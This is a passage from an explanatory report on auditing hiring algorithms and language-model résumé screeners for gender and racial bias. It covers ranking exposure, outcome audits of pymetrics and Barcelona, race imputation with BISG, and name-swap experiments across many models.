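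Skew is hard to interpret near the top of a ranking because places come in whole numbers. If half the candidates are women, women can't fill exactly half of the first three places. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the smallest skew that any order could achieve. Women were still underrepresented in the early places, but the gap had mostly disappeared by about the hundredth. However, the auditors had to infer gender, mostly from first names, and candidates whose profiles they couldn't see made the true shares uncertain. Skew is sensitive to such errors because it takes the logarithm of a ratio.

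Groups can also differ in how long their members stay near the top of a ranking, which a single day's exposure figures would not show. Behzad and colleagues measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top k who have left it by a later day. In the top 25 and the top 50, women's churn was about 7 percentage points higher than men's, so a woman could have less time to be noticed than a man who started in the same position.

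### Exposure is not selection

The logarithmic formula is a guess about how recruiters read. It gives women in places six to ten 35 percent of the attention, but they would get none if the recruiter stopped after five names, and half if the recruiter read all ten with equal care. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) describes better ways to set the weights, such as tracking readers' eye movements or swapping two items and measuring how the clicks change.

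Even accurate weights would only describe who gets looked at. To test who then gets shortlisted, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, recruited 142 people online to choose candidates for ten jobs from lists of 10 or 20 invented profiles. Candidates with European and non-European names were meant to be equally suitable. Some lists ranked candidates by suitability alone. In others, each place had an 80 percent chance of going to a candidate from one group, which was European in some lists and non-European in the rest.

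The two slanted rankings produced gaps in exposure of about the same size in opposite directions, but only one produced a large gap in shortlisting. The researchers measured the shortlisting gap with a formula that equals 1 minus the impact ratio whenever Europeans do better. When the ranking favoured Europeans, the gap was 0.22 in their favour. When it favoured non-Europeans, the gap was 0.01 and still not in their favour. The ranking by suitability led to a shortlisting gap of 0.12, but an audit of exposure alone would have passed that ranking because it gave the two groups nearly equal exposure.

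Part of the explanation is what the participants saw about each candidate. They shortlisted non-European candidates 18 percent of the time when the candidates had European employers and schools, about as often as Europeans, and 12 percent of the time when they had foreign employers and schools and less common wording. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop was prejudice, because the participants weren't professional recruiters and the unusual wording had also lowered the suitability ratings.

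The experiment also showed that position bias, the tendency to prefer a candidate because of their place in the list, varied with the job, so attention doesn't follow one fixed curve. For jobs such as front-end developer, where candidates differed a lot, 18 percent of choices came from the bottom half of the list, compared with 31 percent for jobs such as warehouse work, where most applicants met the requirements. Fabris and colleagues found that when position bias was low, even the slanted rankings had little effect on who was shortlisted. An unequal ranking therefore does more damage in some jobs than in others, and an auditor can't identify those jobs from the ranking's exposure figures.

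### Tracing a gap to its source

Suppose an audit finds that men score higher than women for the same job. The men may have more experience, or the system may respond to names. The measures described so far can't separate these explanations without good data on qualifications, and the Barcelona records, for example, don't have it. Causal methods try to divide the gap by the paths through which gender could have affected the score.

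*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents a dataset of 60,884 artificial résumés in five occupations. The researchers took combinations of gender, race, age, state and education from a US Census Bureau survey, estimated years of experience from a long-running household study, and drew names from official records. Most name-swap tests give a man and a woman identical careers, but in *PopResume* men's and women's careers differ roughly as they do in the population. This lets the researchers examine how much of a gap in screening results those differences explain.

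They sort the features of a résumé into qualifications, meaning education and years of experience, and proxies, meaning name and state of residence. They then estimate the average score under combinations that nobody could observe directly, such as male applicants with the qualifications they would have had as women. An invented example shows how the calculation works:

| Applicants | Average score |
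|---|---|
| Women as they are | 70.0 |
| Men with women's qualifications and women's proxies | 71.0 |
| Men with women's qualifications and men's proxies | 71.6 |
| Men with men's qualifications and women's proxies | 73.0 |
| Men as they are | 74.0 |

The total effect of gender is 74 − 70, or 4 points. The direct effect, with qualifications and proxies held fixed, is 71 − 70, or 1 point. The other 3 points are the indirect effect, which has two parts.

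Changing the qualifications adds 2.0 points if the proxies are still the women's (73.0 − 71.0) and 2.4 if they are already the men's (74.0 − 71.6). Neither order is the right one, so Yu and colleagues take the average, 2.2. Changing the proxies adds 1.0 or 0.6 points, depending on the order, for an average of 0.8. The 4-point gap therefore consists of 1.0 direct, 2.2 through qualifications and 0.8 through proxies. An employer might defend the 2.2 points as a reward for experience, but the rest would be much harder to defend.

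The researchers had several language models score the résumés from 0 to 100, some as text and some as images with or without a photograph. This gave 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and either gender or race. In 53 of them, qualifications and proxies both had a detectable effect. In six, the direct and indirect effects pointed in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have revealed no problem.

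Only qualifications mattered in another six combinations, and only proxies in six more. Those two counts are weak evidence because the researchers used 95 percent confidence intervals, which wrongly detect an effect about one time in twenty, or about six times in 120.

Direct effects are hard to interpret when a model sees only a text résumé. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without photographs, and conclude that the models inferred gender or race from the résumé and used it. But such a model can learn about gender only from what is written on the résumé, and the name is already meant to count as part of the proxy path. If the analysis accounted fully for the name and everything else on the page, no direct effect should remain. Some of it may remain because the researchers grouped some features with many values into broader categories before estimating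 the effects, so anything a particular name revealed beyond its category could be counted as direct. For text résumés, it is safer to add the direct and proxy effects and treat the sum as the part of the gap between groups that measured qualifications don't explain. A direct effect makes more sense with photographs, and adding a photograph noticeably increased it in 8 of 20 pairs.

The researchers acknowledge that deciding which paths are legitimate is also a choice. An address may be a proxy for race, but it also bears on whether a person can get to work. Years of experience count as a qualification here, although women may have fewer of them because earlier employers turned them down. A method that treats experience as a legitimate path accepts the effects of those rejections.

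No one has yet checked the method against a known answer. Yu and colleagues suggest doing this by building models with a deliberate bias, such as a fixed penalty for certain names, and testing whether the analysis detects the penalty on the right path and measures its size correctly.

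## What do the records of real applicants show?

An outcome audit compares the results of real applicants from different groups, rather than those of invented résumés, and it can cover the decisions of both software and recruiters. The pymetrics study, the first to span many employers, found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten and very little against women. But the cause of a gap is rarely clear from such records, and many don't include the applicant's group.

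### How to audit outcomes

The auditor first decides who counts as an applicant and which stage to examine. At Barcelona's public recruitment service, an analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms. A commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist to send to the employer. Galdón-Clavell had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The same person can appear in many records, so a test that treats each record as a different person will make a gap look more certain than it is.

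Next, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group. The Barcelona records gave no gender for 24 percent of entries and no country of origin for 14.5 percent. Some groups were also small. The service shortlisted 3.5 percent of non-binary candidates' entries, compared with 11.9 percent of men's, but that 3.5 percent was only 10 of 285 entries.

The auditor then calculates selection rates for each job, or for the narrowest category the records allow, and tests whether chance could explain the differences. In Barcelona, overall results for men and women were nearly equal, but for full-time jobs the service shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, it shortlisted 12.1 percent of women and 11.7 percent of men.

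An auditor can trace a gap by comparing each group's share of candidates before and after every step. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched with vacancies but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. The drop happened after matching, so a shortage of women registered with the service can't explain it. The analysts may have preferred men, TalentClue may have listed men first, or the men may have been better qualified. The records don't show which, because they contain no qualifications, search terms or reasons for rejection. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody logged whether they did, and the vendor didn't disclose how it ranked profiles.

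To separate these explanations, an auditor would need several things from the vendor and the employer:

- records of everyone the software considered, including the people it filtered out
- each applicant's score, the cut-off, and the version of the model that produced the score
- the recruiter's searches and later decisions
- applicants' qualifications and, ideally, their own statements of gender and race
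- a way to run the software again on the same applicants with one part changed

An audit of one year can also give a misleading picture of another. Barcelona's gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate fix. The gap shrank partly because the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18 percent to 9. But if those overall rates lay midway between men's and women's, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative chances improved as well.

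### One vendor, 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues had much of the data that the Barcelona audit lacked. Pymetrics gave them records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks, and a model turned the results into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and a lower one as a rejection. By this standard, the software recommended an average of 58.2 percent of the applicants for each position.

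The agreement let pymetrics review the findings for 30 days before publication and remove confidential company information, but the company couldn't otherwise edit or block them. It could also start fixing any problem the researchers found and have the paper mention the fix. The researchers' access ended on December 31, 2025, and they had to delete the data and couldn't share it. Anyone else who wants to check the results would therefore need their own agreement with the company, which changed owners in August 2022.

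The table shows how often positions had adverse impact against each group, after the correction for testing many positions. The last column gives the share of each group's applications that went to those positions.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 0.46% | 0.82% |
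| Women | 1.75% | 0.56% |
| Men | 0.10% | 0.02% |

For Black applicants, the 10.62 percent is 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test, and 30.70 percent of Black applicants had applied to at least one of those 82. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320, which is larger because many more of them applied.

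Black applicants sent a quarter of their applications to the tenth of positions that were flagged, partly because those positions were large. They were large partly because the significance test is more likely to flag a large position than an equally unfair small one.

Gender made little difference to the recommendations. When the researchers combined gender with race, they found that 43.84 percent of Black women's applications and 35.43 percent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. Both figures are well above the 25.87 percent for Black applicants as a whole, but they aren't directly comparable with it. Dividing applicants into more and smaller groups makes it more likely that one group will have an unusually high selection rate by chance, and every other group's ratio is calculated against that rate.

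Pymetrics says it tries to remove adverse impact from each model before use. An earlier study, which Pymetrics funded, confirmed that the training of seven models included such a constraint. The later results don't contradict this, because a model can pass a check on one set of people and then produce a gap among those who apply. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't establish why the gaps arose, whether a different model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller gap, or whether the rejected applicants would have done the job badly.

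The records also don't show whom the employers hired. Some employers divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others received scores in five tiers. If a recruiter interviewed only the top tier, the real cut-off was higher than 0.5 and the impact ratio could have been quite different. Because the software scored games, the 10.62 percent isn't an estimate for tools that read résumés, and especially not for language models.

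### Rejected everywhere

A vendor that serves many employers could also keep turning down the same person. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them if the person applied for another position. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so someone who applied to both would have received the same score from each without knowing it. Few people applied to two such companies, but separate models can also give similar scores when they use the same game results.

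Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of applicants who were rejected every time with the share expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 40, 50 and 30 percent. With independent decisions, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percent, of the people who applied for all three would be rejected for all three. A higher observed share means the same people tend to be rejected each time.

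At every number of applications, the share of people who got no recommendation was higher than it would have been if rejections were independent. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got none. If each position had rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average rate, and the rejections had been independent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got none. That result gets the most attention, but it concerns only about 21 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications. About 84 percent of applicants applied only once.

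The excess doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the repeated rejections. Some applicants may suit fewer jobs, and independent recruiters would keep rejecting them too. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so unsuccessful applicants are overrepresented among people with many applications.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce, and Bommasani and colleagues think this suggests that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive of centralised screening. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to keep failing, whoever did the screening. A better comparison would follow the same real people through several unrelated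 vendors.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. Everyone passed at least 52 models, but someone who passed only 52 would have about a one-in-three chance of failing all of ten models chosen at random. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions connected to their real choices through other applicants. They needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

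Theorists disagree about how much of this to blame on the shared algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can end up with worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method. When employers use different methods, one may notice a good candidate whom another missed, but a shared algorithm makes the same mistake everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that using different methods has this advantage when the shared algorithm is no better than the alternatives, but they doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of someone being rejected by every employer.

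Fewer people would be rejected everywhere if employers replaced the shared vendor with tools that made unrelated mistakes. But if the new tools were trained on similar data, they might reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen even with models from different companies.

### Searching as a recruiter

Outsiders can do part of an audit without the vendor's help by searching for candidates from a recruiter's account and recording the order in which they appear. Chen, Ma and colleagues did this on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (2018). They searched for 35 job titles in 20 American cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names and used regression to compare men and women with similar job titles, skills, education and experience.

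Men ranked slightly higher than women in all 12 versions of the analysis that Chen and colleagues report in the supplement to their paper, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The versions cover the top 100 and top 1,000 candidates on each site, with and without matching similar men and women. The regressions predict the base-2 logarithm of a candidate's place in the list. The largest gender coefficient, −0.071, would put a man about 5 percent closer to the top than a similar woman, or about 48th where she was 50th. The smallest, −0.012, would move him up by less than half a place.

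These effects would rarely change whom a recruiter contacts, except near the bottom of a page. They also don't show that the sites used gender. The sites may have used other information that differed between men and women and that the researchers couldn't see, such as how recruiters had responded to a candidate before.

LinkedIn examined its own recruiter search and changed it. According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, the new version gave gender-representative results for 95 percent of searches, up from 50 percent. It fills each place with the highest-scoring candidate from whichever gender is furthest behind its share of the matching candidates. If women are 40 percent of those candidates, four of the first ten places should go to women.

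In 2025, Behzad and colleagues checked the result from outside the company, using a cheaper recruiter account at $170 a month. They ran 78 searches and recorded about 26,000 candidates. The account hid the details of people too distant from its owner in LinkedIn's network, so the main test used only 12 searches in which less than 1 percent of candidates were hidden. On average, women fell further below their share of the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 places than expected from LinkedIn's published results, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

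The cause is harder to identify. LinkedIn may have changed its method since describing it in 2019, or may assign gender differently from the auditors. Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap further down the lists as a sign that LinkedIn still corrects for gender. That inference is weak because women's share of the places counted so far must approach their share of the whole list as the count nears the end. Some lists contained fewer than 200 people, so the first 100 places made up most of the list.

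A controlled experiment would have been more informative. The auditors wanted to add invented candidates who differed only in chosen details, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks got in the way. They ask LinkedIn for test accounts that real recruiters can't see, direct access to search results, and documentation of how the ranking works. Even then, an outsider would see only the ranking, because LinkedIn and the employers hold the records of whom recruiters contacted and hired.

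### When nobody recorded race

Applicants are usually the best source of information about their own group membership, but many are never asked or don't answer. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's American members have told it their race, according to Behzad and colleagues. In the pymetrics data, about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could decide whether to let the company ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted both the positions with adverse impact and the people affected. They are very likely right about the totals, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.62 percent, because employers who let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those who didn't.

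Auditors who lack answers often infer race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula, in which the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to":

Pr(race | surname, area) ∝ Pr(surname | race) × Pr(race | area)

Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 1,000 White Americans have a certain surname, and that an applicant with this name lives in an area that is 20 percent Black and 80 percent White. The two products are:

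Black: 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.0010

White: 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008

Dividing each by their sum, 0.0018, gives a 56 percent chance that the applicant is Black and a 44 percent chance that the applicant is White. If the area were 60 percent Black, the chance that the applicant is Black would be 88 percent. In a real example from LinkedIn's *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), the method gives someone called Diaz in ZIP code 90403 an 81 percent chance of being Hispanic and a 13 percent chance of being White. A variant of the method also uses the first name.

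The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. This fails if, for example, people of Vietnamese and Indian descent live in different areas but the census counts both as Asian. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the problem by using voter lists to see which surnames occur where. The census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names.

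Wrong guesses about applicants' race can hide a gap in selection rates. Suppose 900 applicants from the first area have the surname in the example, of whom 500 are Black and 400 are White. The software advances 14 percent of the Black applicants and 20 percent of the White ones, a ratio of 0.70. An auditor who labels all 900 as Black will count 70 + 80 = 150 successes, or 16.7 percent. The ratio to a correctly labelled White group at 20 percent is then 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. Counting each person as 56 percent Black and 44 percent White doesn't solve this, because White applicants' successes still raise the estimated rate for Black applicants.

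Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the software penalises only distinctively Black surnames, the method will correctly label most of the applicants who are penalised. But it may label Black applicants with other surnames as White, which leaves their better results out of the Black group's rate.

Auditors without addresses have even less information about race. The gender labels that Behzad and colleagues used were fairly reliable, matching hand labels on 95 percent of 5,700 profiles, but for race they had only first and last names. The software they used to sort people into four racial groups agreed with human annotators only 65.5 percent of the time. With just two groups, White and everyone else, agreement rose to 72 percent. The annotators were also guessing, from names and photographs, and agreed with each other on the four groups 82 percent of the time.

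The usual margin of error doesn't cover any of this. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that many studies treat the inferred probabilities as if they were known exactly, so their estimates look more certain than they are.

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, offer a correction for the bias in the estimates themselves. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race, location and other recorded characteristics. That may be reasonable when names play no part in the decision. But a résumé screener often reads the applicant's name, and one purpose of an audit is to find out whether the name affects the result.

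## Do language models favour some names over others when they screen résumés?

In most tests of language models released since 2024, the same résumé does slightly better under a woman's name than a man's. Results for race are less settled. The largest comparison found that, on average, newer models either favour Black applicants' names or treat them the same as White applicants' names, but other researchers found that some models rate Black men lower. The evidence comes from name-swap tests, in which a researcher submits the same application under names associated with different groups and compares the answers. Records of real applicants can rarely show whether a name affected a decision, because people with different names also have different careers. Economists developed name-swap tests to study human employers, and researchers usually compare the models' results with theirs.

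### Swapping names on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names much more common among either White or Black babies, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were much more common among Black babies but weren't recognised as Black by many people.

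Most advertisements got four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé was randomly given a Black name and the other a White name. Over thousands of applications, résumés with Black names and those with White names were therefore of about the same quality, so a persistent difference in callbacks had to come from the names.

Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.20 percentage points. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for applicants with White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for those with Black names.

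The gap is a net figure, since Black applicants received more callbacks than white applicants for some advertisements. Of 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 led to no callbacks and 63 led to equal numbers for each race. White applicants received more callbacks for 111 and Black applicants for 46. Some of those 46 employers may have preferred a résumé for reasons unrelated to the Black name on it.

Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with distinctively Black names don't represent all Black applicants. Their study measured callbacks rather than job offers.

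For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names within 30 days, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Software may have screened some of these applications, so the gap reflects employers' whole process, not just recruiters' judgment.

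The original study's abstract and main regression both support a racial gap of 2.1 points. Some later work gives the gap as 1.6 points, supposedly after adjusting for employer and occupation. That adjustment should hardly change the result, because nearly every job received equal numbers of Black and White names. The original study does report 1.6 for other quantities, including the racial gap for the baseline applicant in a more detailed analysis (a man under 40 who lists no clubs, pronouns or associate degree). That figure may be the source of the confusion.

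### Fourteen models, one question

The test is cleaner with software because a model that handles each request separately can be given exact copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. An employer who received two identical résumés would become suspicious.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on fourteen models from eight companies. They took 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but different first and last names, taken from the lists in the two field experiments. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer, with only yes or no, whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

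GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both members of a pair the same answer 22,628 times. It advanced only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. Dividing the difference by the total number of pairs gives the callback gap:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether chance could produce this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the split pairs. The other pairs affect the size of the gap, but they contain no evidence about which name the model prefers. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side. With b and c standing for the two counts, the formula is:

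χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, so a value of 186 rules out chance for practical purposes. An ordinary comparison of two pass rates would ignore the pairing and give weaker evidence, equivalent to a value of about 66. The four pairs for one posting aren't fully independent, so the researchers also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

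The table gives the results for all fourteen models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model. The third column shows the share of profiles that each model advanced in the race test.

| Model | Release date in the paper | Advanced | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
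| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
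| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

No model after GPT-3.5 significantly favoured White names or men. The racial gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. With that correction, seven models significantly favoured Black names and nine significantly favoured women.

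GPT-3.5's racial gap almost exactly matches the employers' gap of 2.1 percentage points. But GPT-3.5 advanced about nine applicants in ten, so its impact ratio for Black names was about 0.98, compared with 0.92 in the experiment by Kline and colleagues and 0.67 in the one by Bertrand and Mullainathan. The biggest gap in the table is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women. It advanced roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a ratio of about 0.79, which is the only model result that would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

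A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-oss-120b advanced only the White name in 1,382 pairs and only the Black name in 1,421, which together make twice as many split pairs as GPT-3.5 had. Some of these splits may have occurred because the model's answers vary even when the name stays the same. Gao and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer and report no repeat runs under the same name. Nghiem and colleagues used such runs in their study of summaries to separate this variation from the effect of names.

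The gap between two names' scores also can't show whether one name raised the score or the other lowered it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this by adding a version of each résumé without a name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with any type of name, male or female, Black, Hispanic or White, than with no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified human-resources candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

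Gao's prompt gave the models the employer, job title, location and posting date, but no duties or requirements. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the models can do before answering. An employer might well supply the full posting and leave reasoning on, and the experiment doesn't show whether either change would widen or narrow the gaps.

Two details in the paper look wrong or need explaining. With the same prompt, GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 percent of profiles in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, a year after the date given in the paper, so either the date or the model's name is wrong. Neither problem affects the broad pattern, but both matter to anyone using the results for a particular model.

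### A reversal that starts from one model

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across model generations. However, GPT-3.5 is the only earlier model in their comparison, and results from other studies of GPT-3.5 conflict with theirs.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and assigned names at random, so averaging over many résumés balanced qualifications across groups, as matched pairs do in Gao's test. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

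Such small differences matter because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five. An average loss of 0.3 points could mean that about six applicants in a hundred lost five points and the rest lost nothing. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, it would hire about 35 percent of applicants. Compared with similar White men, the chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women, and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

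GPT-3.5 favoured men in one study and women in the other. An's main prompt gave only the job title, but adding real postings from Indeed didn't change the overall results, so missing job details don't easily explain the difference. The studies also differed in whether they asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision, and in how many applicants passed. They may also have used different versions of the model.

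Studies can disagree even when they test the same version of a model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same GPT-3.5 release, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias and the other none. Gao and colleagues report that an early test by Veldanda and colleagues also found no detectable bias by race or gender, but they criticise the test for using real résumés that differed in education, experience and skills, which makes a small effect of race hard to isolate.

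The evidence about the period after 2023 is better because it covers thirteen models, but it shows no steady trend. Gao and colleagues suggest that models first shifted towards minority applicants and then towards neutrality. GPT-5.4-mini fits that account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest preference for Black names.

### Matching models and rare names

Tests of embedding models, which screening tools use to match résumés with job descriptions, seem at first to contradict the newer results most sharply.

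Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of each résumé, choosing Williams because Black and White Americans account for similar shares of people with that surname. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to it and checked whether the groups were equally represented. They ran 27 tests for race and 27 for gender, one for each combination of model and occupation across nine occupations.

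White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the race tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men had an advantage in 51.9 percent of the gender tests and women in 11.1 percent. These percentages don't measure how large the advantages were.

The race result depended on how common the names were. For the main comparison, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the comparison with White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent.

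The first version is closer to what applicants would experience, because employers receive more applications from people with common White names than from people with rare ones. The second is better at separating the effect of race from the effect of rarity. If a tool marks down rare names, Black applicants who have them lose interviews even if race isn't the cause, but an engineer who assumed it was might try to fix the wrong thing.

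The gender results are also hard to interpret, and they don't justify concluding that embedding models in general favour men. Men did better when the researchers pooled the races. But among Black names, the models favoured women in 66.7 percent of tests and men in 14.8 percent, and among White names they favoured women slightly more often than men.

Shortening the résumés to a name and a job title raised the share of tests that showed a gender difference from 63 percent to 85.2 percent, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women. The name presumably had more influence on the match because the résumé contained less other information.

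### The same model, asked differently

Two studies can test the same model and reach different conclusions about whether it is biased. In Gao's yes-or-no test, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women almost identically, while Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured women. When Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked both models for scores instead, in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Gemini clearly favoured women and Llama showed no significant preference.

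To test screening in a Japanese setting, Hoffstedde and colleagues converted 60 real American résumés into the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format, and gave each one twelve men's and twelve women's first names with the surname Sato. Five models read prompts in Japanese and scored candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher overall. That gap is equivalent to women getting one extra point in about 16 of every 100 comparisons and equal scores in the rest.

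The preference for women was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. It appeared for managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses, so the models weren't simply matching women to jobs that women usually do. They also gave women higher marks for fitting into a Japanese workplace, although women hold only about 11 percent of managerial posts in Japan.

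Other audits that Hoffstedde and colleagues describe mostly found that models favour women. Gaebler and colleagues found racial disparities and a modest preference for women. Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions, and nearly all favoured women. In *JobFair*, Wang and colleagues tested ten models on healthcare, finance and construction jobs. Seven marked men down in at least one industry, and two of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, did so in all three. The GPT-3.5 result is another that contradicts Gao's.

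The studies don't agree on every kind of output. Keita's models estimated higher salaries for men, partly because of the added descriptions, while three of the four models that Roy and colleagues tested showed no significant name effects.

Results for race also depend on what the model is asked to do. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant racial gap in Gao's test, but in *FAIRE* (2025), which asked for scores, it scored Black and Asian résumés about a third of a point lower. GPT-4o's scores favoured Asian résumés, most clearly for jobs in IT and business development. When GPT-4o ranked résumés instead, the clearest difference was that Native American résumés ranked higher than Black ones.

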